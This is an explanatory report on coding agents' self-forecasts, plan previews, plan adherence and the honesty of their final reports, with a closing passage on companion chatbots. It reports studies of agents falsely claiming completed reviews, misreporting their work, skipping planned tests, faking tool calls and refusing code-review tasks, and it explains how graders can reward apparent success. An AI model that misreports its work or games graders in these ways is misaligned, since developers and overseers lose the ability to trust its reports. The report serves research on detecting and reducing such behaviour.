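A coding agent's forecast has to cover more work than a chatbot's hedge about a single answer. The agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, may work for 15 minutes and change several files before anyone looks at the result. A developer has to decide beforehand whether to give it the task, and afterwards how carefully to check its work. A forecast such as "72% likely to succeed" would help with both decisions if it were accurate.

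At least one company has sold a coding agent that makes such forecasts. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes how its agent, Devin, rates its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session and again once it has a plan. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks the developer clarifying questions. Cognition reports that green ratings were twice as likely as red ones to lead to a merged pull request, which is a change accepted into the project's code. The merge rates could be 80% and 40%, or 20% and 10%, and a green rating would justify much more trust in the first case.

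### Eliciting and scoring a forecast

Researchers usually get a forecast by asking for the chance of success as a percentage. The answer may depend on what the agent has seen, so Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked at three stages. At each stage, the forecaster was a separate agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes) and could explore the modified code.

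In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked coding agents after every command they ran how likely they were to complete the task.

Both teams measured discrimination with the AUC, and overconfidence as the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Kaddour's team also used the Brier score, which reflects calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If an agent succeeds at a rate $p$ and gives the same forecast $q$ for every task, its Brier score is

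$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and always forecasts 35% scores 0.23. Another agent with the same success rate has to score below 0.23 for its forecasts to be more useful than always forecasting the average.

### One hundred tasks and three models

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with tests that check whether a patch works. A typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. The table shows the results for three models. The last row uses the formula above with $q = p$.

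| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
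| Brier score, before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score, after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score, always forecasting the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every average forecast was far too high. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, leaving almost no room to rank one task above another. A developer would have achieved a better Brier score by assuming the model's average success rate for every task than by using any of these forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, her estimate of that rate could have been off by up to 28 percentage points and still beaten the best forecasts in the table.

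For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a higher AUC than ordinary forecasts made afterwards, even though the forecaster had seen less. The differences could easily be due to chance. Claude's AUC, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The pattern also may not hold for other kinds of work. On long web searches, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early confidence predicted failure poorly and that there was substantial overconfidence at the end.

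One failed patch shows how seeing the work might make a forecast worse. The task was to add a new dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the patch needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath qutebrowser, and the agent couldn't look it up. After seeing the patch, the reviewer gave 82% because the changes were plausible and the "logic seems sound", though sound logic doesn't rule out a wrong name.

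A favourable review was too weak as evidence to justify that jump. Across the three models, reviewers gave 72% of failing patches a rating of 70% or more. Even if they had rated every working patch that highly, such a rating would be only about 1.4 times (1/0.72) as likely for a working patch as for a failing one. Multiplying the original odds of 45 to 55 by 1.4 gives a probability of about 53% that the patch works, well below 82%.

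The reviewers were also at a disadvantage because they could read the code but not run the tests. Agents can judge their results far better when they have a reliable way to check them. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents wrote mathematics in a form that a computer can verify. Their final reports of success or failure were right in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, but most software projects have no check as conclusive as this.

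The agents became less confident as they worked. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average forecast fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67% and Claude's from 58% to 17%. Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a developer couldn't use the drop to decide when to step in. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Gemini may be an exception, because its forecasts became better at distinguishing successes from failures (its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64).

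### Asking the agent to look for bugs

An agent that reviews a patch tends to look for signs that the patch works, so Kaddour and colleagues tried prompting the agent to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch didn't handle, before giving a forecast. This lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and cut the share of failing patches rated 70% or more from 72% to 45%. The reviews also took nearly twice as many steps, and the cost of each rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

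One failed patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found the change convincing and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after following the data further and finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the reply.

The bug-hunting reviewer can still miss bugs. In another of the paper's examples, it found only "minor concerns" in a failing patch and gave it an 85% chance of success, compared with the ordinary reviewer's 92%.

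### Lowering forecasts and telling good work from bad

The bug-hunting prompt could improve an overconfident agent's calibration by lowering all its forecasts, or by lowering them mainly for bad patches, which would also help a developer choose which patches to check. With GPT, the prompt lowered forecasts by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at telling good patches from bad ones. With Gemini the drops were 5 and 18 points, and with Claude 8 and 16. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

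The forecasts made during the work show that calibration can mean little by itself. Three quarters of the way through, GPT's forecasts had a calibration error of 0.19, well below the 0.30 it got by looking for bugs. The error was lower because the forecast probabilities had fallen. Their AUC was only 0.53, so they were close to useless for telling which attempts would succeed.

If the only fault is that forecasts are too high, rescaling them is cheaper than a second review. Platt scaling, the kind of correction described earlier for chatbots' overconfidence, cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. (That may flatter the method, since 100 tasks are few for both fitting and testing a curve.)

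Rescaling a model's confidence can't add information that its forecasts lack. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) rescaled the confidence of four small models that wrote short programs. For one of them, CodeLlama, this cut the Brier score on a set of introductory problems from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama solved 46% of these problems, so a forecast of 46% for every problem would also have scored 0.248.

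Simple rescaling is enough when a decision depends on the average success rate. A team that plans to give an agent 20 tasks can use a rescaled success forecast of 35% to set aside time for about 13 failures. Rescaling is also enough when the raw forecasts already rank tasks well, because it keeps their order. For the same reason, it doesn't help a developer who has time to check only five of 20 finished patches if the forecasts barely distinguish good patches from bad ones.

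### Reasonable decisions from wrong forecasts

An agent may also use its own forecast to decide whether to start a task or ask for help. Devin, for example, waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise goes ahead.

Barkan and colleagues tested how models decide whether to accept work by offering them a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if its program worked and losing $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and the researchers warned it in the instructions that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

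Only some models learned from this. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet could already predict somewhat better than chance which tasks it could do. It did not get better at this, but it began to profit from it once it turned down the tasks it was least sure of. Every model's average forecast of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

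The models' decisions were nearly always sensible given their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above a fairly consistent level, and all were somewhat cautious about risk. But a sensible rule gives bad results when the forecast is wrong. Suppose success earns $1 and failure costs $3. An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success expects to gain 20 cents and should accept. If its real chance is 50%, it will lose $1 on average.

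*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that couldn't or shouldn't be completed as requested, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. Developers would need to hear about such obstacles early. According to *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that carried on until they failed at an impossible task used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as those that stopped early.

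Barkan's team also tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software problems. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, whereas confidence fell in Kaddour's study. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the way the researchers asked for estimates may also explain the different results. Barkan's agents judged their own progress, while Kaddour's forecasters inspected another agent's unfinished work for "signs of confusion".

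Sonnet's forecasts became more informative at first because its confidence rose quickly on tasks it would complete. Later its confidence also rose gradually on tasks it would fail, and the improvement disappeared. Models that reason at length were no better at these forecasts than other models, although they did much better on the life-expectancy questions in the previous section.

### Newer models

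Coding agents have improved so much that the gaps in both studies are probably out of date. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 89.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, so even a forecast of 100% for every task would be less than 11 points too high. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that its model solved 60% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, and 65% after further training. Overconfidence can therefore shrink because agents solve more tasks, even if they get no better at predicting which ones they will fail.

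Neither study seems to have a published repeat with the strongest current models, but *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested a fairly recent one, GLM-5.2. Models forecast their chance of success before each task, such as setting up a server by typing commands, and their actual success rate was measured over 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

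This is a clear improvement on the gaps of 35 points or more that Kaddour's team found in forecasts made before the work began. But GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. It solved about 73% of those tasks, and forecasting 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better.

Training can also improve forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its attempts turned out. This cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a text-based game about household chores. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If coding agents behaved similarly, their forecasts would be more useful for deciding which tasks to delegate than which patches to trust.

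### What developers do with forecasts

No published study seems to have tested how developers use an agent's forecast for a whole task, so the closest evidence comes from other settings. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people who were more confident in an AI's accuracy delegated more decisions to it in simulated tasks such as correcting grammar and planning travel, but the simulations included no coding. *Waypoint* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing uncertainty changed how programmers inspected generated code.

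Developers seem to want what a good forecast would offer. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most would give agents more autonomy if the agents completed work reliably. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An inflated forecast could give them another reason not to check closely, but this is untested. A good experiment would show some developers the agent's forecast, some its past results and some neither, then count the bad patches they accepted and the tasks they did themselves that the agent could have done.

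### Showing the agent's record

Past results are the obvious alternative to a forecast. An agent could report that it had solved 35 of the last 100 similar tasks, and the Brier scores above suggest that this would have been more use than anything the three models forecast. A record can also be more detailed than a single average. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats tasks like exam questions and estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of success is

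$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is the agent's ability and $d$ is the task's difficulty. An agent with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance at a difficulty of −1 and a 27% chance at a difficulty of 1. The method estimates difficulty from features of the task, so it can make predictions for tasks that no agent has tried.

The main difficulty is deciding which tasks count as similar. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict one column of a table from the others. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between tables, and the rest was between columns of the same table. Performance on one column was therefore little guide to performance on others in that table. The share between tables rose to 53% when the researchers accounted for how predictable each column was,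 which supports taking difficulty into account. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also a comparatively unreliable guide. These findings may not hold for coding tasks.

A record also needs a definition of success. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would often reject code that passes the tests. Counting merged changes comes closer to measuring what developers want, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) did this for 33,596 pull requests, by agent and type of task. But people choose which tasks to give each agent, so if an agent gets the easy ones, its merge rate will overstate its ability.

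A small record of past tasks gives an imprecise estimate of an agent's success rate. An agent that has completed seven of ten tasks in a developer's own project could have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. A large public record is more precise but less relevant to that project, and either record can go out of date when the company updates the model.

A company could attach a measured success rate to each level of forecast. Devin, for example, could show developers the share of green tasks that ended in a merged change, and the total number of green tasks, instead of telling them that green is twice as good as red. The ratings would still rank tasks as well as they do now, and developers would also know how often green tasks succeed.

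## Agents that announce plans and report their work

A developer who sees a green rating from Devin still doesn't know what Devin will change. A coding agent can give her a plan of its changes before it starts and a report of what it did afterwards. Both are explicit signals that she can check against the agent's log of every file it opened and every command it ran.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of information that an agent can give. The first is its current state, as when it warns of an error. The second is its reasons, as when a driving assistant explains why it is behaving differently in bad weather. The third is its future plan, as when a cleaning robot projects its intended path. A coding agent might report that a test has failed, that it failed because a setting is missing, and that it will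 add the setting and rerun the test.

People who know a task well can often work out the reasons and the plan from the current state alone, while newcomers need to be told. Li and colleagues also recommend giving reasons and plans before the work starts and keeping messages short during it. They offer this as design advice and did not test it.

### Plan previews

Several coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the code and writes a plan but changes nothing until the developer approves it. A developer who reads the plan can correct a misunderstanding with little effort. Of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint*, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. That is reasonable when changes are easy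 to undo, but another practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

People also struggle to recognise bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound. Averaged across tasks, participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed ones and the same share of the sound ones, even though the flawed plans were for the riskier tasks.

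Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. One flawed plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Of the people who could edit this plan, 10% to 13% got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't. But people also made good plans worse. On one task with a sound plan, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

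*Waypoint* describes a tool that makes plans easier to question. It highlights the agent's assumptions and decisions, and lets developers comment on any part of the plan or add conditions that the finished work must meet. Sixteen developers planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the tool, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with the tool and 8 minutes in the ordinary mode.

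The developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4), and 15 of the 16 said the tool helped them understand what the agent would do. However, they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. Such a short quiz could easily miss a modest improvement, but their greater confidence isn't good evidence that they understood more.

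Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a plan mode for spreadsheets with 24 people. The agent asked clarifying questions and then proposed up to seven one-sentence steps, which users could edit or run a few at a time. People liked this version better and needed fewer rounds of changes afterwards, but their finished spreadsheets were much the same as those they made without a plan. (The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.)

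### Whether agents follow their plans

A plan can mislead even a careful reader if the agent then does something else. Some developers review the code less thoroughly, assuming that agents follow their plans, according to earlier interviews that *Waypoint* cites.

After the *Waypoint* study, agents carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision. The plans contained 51 commitments that the developers had asked for, and the agents kept 42 of them. They kept 31 of 33 in plans made with the tool and 11 of 18 in plans made in the ordinary mode. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance if the commitments were independent, but many came from the same people, and the two groups of plans contained different kinds of commitment.

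Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. A user could easily miss these breaches, because a program can work even if the agent skips those steps. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests, including one whose agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Another 16 programs that agents wrote without any plan also passed.

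*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 attempts at software problems by agents using four language models, and varied the plans the agents had to follow. Agents solved more problems with a standard plan, and periodic reminders helped them stick to it. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, which makes it more worrying that people can damage good plans by editing them.

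Another 2026 test, SPADE-Bench, scores how far an agent's actions depart from the plan it declared. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using simulated tools and putting the agent under pressure. SPADE-Bench treats such departures as a sign of strategic deception, but an agent may also change course because it has learned something new. The scoring rules in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) allow for this by comparing an agent's later actions with the new plan if the agent explicitly revises the old one. They ignore whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded. A user who isn't told about a revision will still expect the agent to follow the original plan.

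### Check-ins and progress updates

An agent can also stop and ask before it does something the user may not expect. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that organises someone's week. It could reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting without asking. The paper notes that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that asking achieves little if the person lacks the time or knowledge to judge. One of the *Waypoint* interviewees said that constant confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

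A simple rule shows how this habit reduces the value of asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, $d$ the chance that she would notice this when asked, $L$ the cost of the unwanted action and $c$ the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose that she would lose an hour if the agent deleted the wrong folder, and that answering a question takes her a minute. If she always reads the question, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is above 1.7%. If needless questions have led her to approve nine out of ten without reading them, $d$ falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 17%. Below that threshold, asking takes more of her time on average than it saves, even though she would still lose an hour to a mistake.

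Letting users correct the agent's actions helped on one of the tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute*, though most still got the wrong result. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of people who could correct it got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who could only watch.

Progress updates are less disruptive than questions. Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet prototype marked each step of the plan as pending, in progress or done, so a user could see why a table was only half finished. But users have to understand the updates. One of six people who tried an early version of *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate a computer's screen, complained that its updates looked like debugging logs. Updates can also be false. In the spreadsheet prototype, the agent itself marked the steps as done, so it could have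 marked a step that it hadn't finished.

### What agents report when they finish

Developers rarely watch agents work, according to the interviews that *Waypoint* cites, so they often read only the final report. Smyth and colleagues created OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to test whether these reports are true. Agents had to review a set of files, write a one-page brief and explain what their review had covered. Two of the five tasks involved documents (a software team's backlog and 240 mathematical proofs). The other three involved code; in one, agents had to check whether a payments service was ready for release.

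Each set contained between 100 and 519 files and fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested. The tools all worked, and the instructions did not encourage the agents to cheat. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To check the reports, the researchers first identified the lines of text that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as "touched" if at least one of these lines showed up in the output of the agent's tools. Seeing the file's name was not enough. They also counted files read by subagents, which are helpers an agent can delegate work to. They did not judge whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

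Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of files the agent had touched. If the list was missing some of the files to be reviewed, the model classified the report as falsely claiming a complete review, not mentioning the gap, or admitting it. The researchers had the model judge each of these reports eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of them, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily right.

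*AgentDecept* (2026) similarly compares reports with a time-ordered record of what the agent did, and separates misleading reports from honestly reported failures. Unlike OverclaimBench, it also tests how agents report under pressure.

In 67.9% of the OverclaimBench runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the reports on those runs, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review and 27.5% did not mention the gap. The table gives the results for each model as percentages of its runs, except in the last column.

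| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
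| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

The false claims are clearer evidence than the omissions, because a reviewer may have good reason to read selectively. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof but reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra's report was true but omitted that it had not opened 85 of a program's 221 modules. It said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which a reader could easily take to mean that it had read them.

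A claim of a complete review was more likely to be false than true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366 of the runs where it was true, 53% of the claims would have been false.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that would no longer trigger a response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The comparison combines tasks of different difficulty, which may account for part of the gap. But agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

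Even a true claim of coverage doesn't guarantee a good review. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half the lines. Some agents also read a faulty proof, restated the wrong step in its correct form and then certified that they had checked the argument line by line.

In another experiment with six of the models, the researchers compared runs where agents had to use subagents with runs where they couldn't. With subagents, the agents found more of the planted defects (70% instead of 50%) and left fewer reviews incomplete (195 of 600 instead of 342). The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, which Smyth and colleagues take as evidence that delegation doesn't make agents more honest. But a user would have received fewer misleading reports overall, in about 31% of all runs instead of 46%.

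These rates shouldn't be applied to every kind of task. The researchers designed the tasks to make a thorough review demanding, after simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may do better or worse.

### False claims in everyday work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues classified 339 claims that coding agents made in real conversations with developers. In each case, the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded that it was false or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category.

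| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | The agent reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent said a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged before the fix existed |

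Many of these agents had done real work and passed tests. The one that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before sending its changes to the wrong place. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The test passed and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each problem, and the agents worked on it for an average of 12.7 more minutes. A few long cases raised these averages, and the medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. The collection contains only false claims that users noticed and agents conceded, so it may not represent those that nobody notices.

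Yang and colleagues also checked 435 reports from randomly chosen conversations, whether or not anyone had complained, to find out how common false claims are. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 contained two or more. The conversations came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate inside companies could be different.

### Why admissions may deserve more belief

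*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well coding agents build and improve other agents. It compared 61 of the agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports in which agents said they had finished, and none of the 21 in which they admitted partial work or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that the final version of its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had never run that version.

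If both kinds of report were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. One possible reason that admissions of failure were more reliable is that agents have little to gain from a false one if their training rewarded success.

Admissions are also easier to get right than claims of success, because one failure makes "everything works" false, while "some parts don't work yet" is true of most unfinished software. The agents in this study did so badly that almost any admission was likely to be true. On the tasks of building an agent from scratch, the best model averaged 19 points out of 100. The sample is also small, so the true rate of contradicted admissions could be as high as about 16%.

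However, it is usually safer to believe an agent that says its work is incomplete than one that says it has finished. If the admission is wrong, the user checks something that was already finished, whereas a false claim of completion may lead her to release a program with a serious fault. A good admission also tells her where to look. After reviewing some of the proofs in OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 stated how many it had read from each folder and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its report.

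An agent's admission of a gap is not evidence that its work is good. In OverclaimBench, agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the errors were hard to find. If developers start to reward admissions in training, agents may learn to add them whether or not they are true, which would remove one reason to believe them.

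### Training that rewards apparent success

Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because their training rewards them for seeming to succeed. Suppose an agent has done only part of a task. Its grader gives 1 point for a complete job, 0.6 for an honest report of a partial one, and 0 for a false claim of completion that it catches. If the grader catches a share $q$ of false claims, a false claim scores $1-q$ on average. The agent therefore scores higher by making one if the grader catches fewer than 40% of them, and a grader that reads only the report will catch few.

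Raising the reward for honest partial work would also remove the incentive to lie, but if the reward were too close to 1, the agent would have little reason to finish.

Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a system trained to predict the output of software tools. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy didn't.

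A second possible explanation is that the training tasks were too easy. If an agent always finishes the work it reports in training, rewarding it for finishing a task is no different from rewarding it for saying that the task is finished. Its reports and its work differ only later, on long or tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, and both could be true.

OpenAI tried to prevent such false claims in a later model, GPT-5, by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet in OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. If OpenAI trained these models the same way, nobody has tested them without that training, so it may still have helped. It may also have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skipped part of a possible one.

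Developers now look for overclaiming in their own models and describe it in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and known faults. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and acknowledges in the card for Opus 5 that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Outsiders can use these measures to check a model against its developer's published standards for honesty, but each developer chooses its own tests, so comparing companies still requires a common test such as OverclaimBench.

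### Making reports easier to trust

One remedy is to tie each claim in a report to evidence from the log. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim name the version of the program it is about, the conditions under which the agent checked it and anything still unverified. The agent that tested the plugin could then have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in program but that nobody had tried it with the real one. The *Waypoint* tool prompts agents to attach this kind of evidence. They attached it to all 161 conditions they could check themselves and left another 49 for a person to judge. The study didn't examine whether the evidence was sound or whether developers would read it.

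An agent can cite genuine evidence that doesn't support its claim. One agent reported that a fix was running properly on the live service, but the health check it relied on was for an older version. The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

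Another remedy is to have reports show what the agent skipped. Asking the agent to do this is not enough, because OverclaimBench already asked agents what their reviews had covered. But the software around the agent could add the information automatically. OverclaimBench counts touched files without using a language model, and a coding tool could do the same and print "opened 175 of 221 files" under every report. That would expose a false claim to have read everything, but not a false claim that a repair works, and overstated success was by far the most common problem in Yang and colleagues' collection.

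Catching those claims requires an independent check of the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, guided by their categories, to compare each claim with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When simply asked to find such claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The people who labelled the claims may have made some of the same mistakes as the detector, so the true figures could be lower.

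Developers could use such a detector in training, but agents might learn to write false claims that it misses, or to claim very little. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one overcautious, to check that the accurate one scores best.

For now, a detector that misses about one false claim in eight can help a developer decide what to check, but she still has to do some of the checking herself. Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims that determine what she accepts or releases. A wrong count of to-do items does little harm, but if she wrongly believes the released version includes a security fix, her users remain exposed.

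## Companion chatbots that say they are not human

Nobody needs a log to check a chatbot's statement that it is not human, but it is less clear whether the statement changes what users expect. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.AI, are a hard case because people talk to them as friends or partners, often over long periods.

These chatbots also constantly give users implicit cues that suggest they are human. A companion has a name, remembers what its user told it last week and may say that it missed her. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) lists language, demonstrations of memory and emotional responsiveness among the features that lead people to see AI as human-like. Users can know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. Some cues come from the app rather than the chatbot itself. Character.AI shows people who try to delete their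 accounts a message about losing "the love we shared", according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

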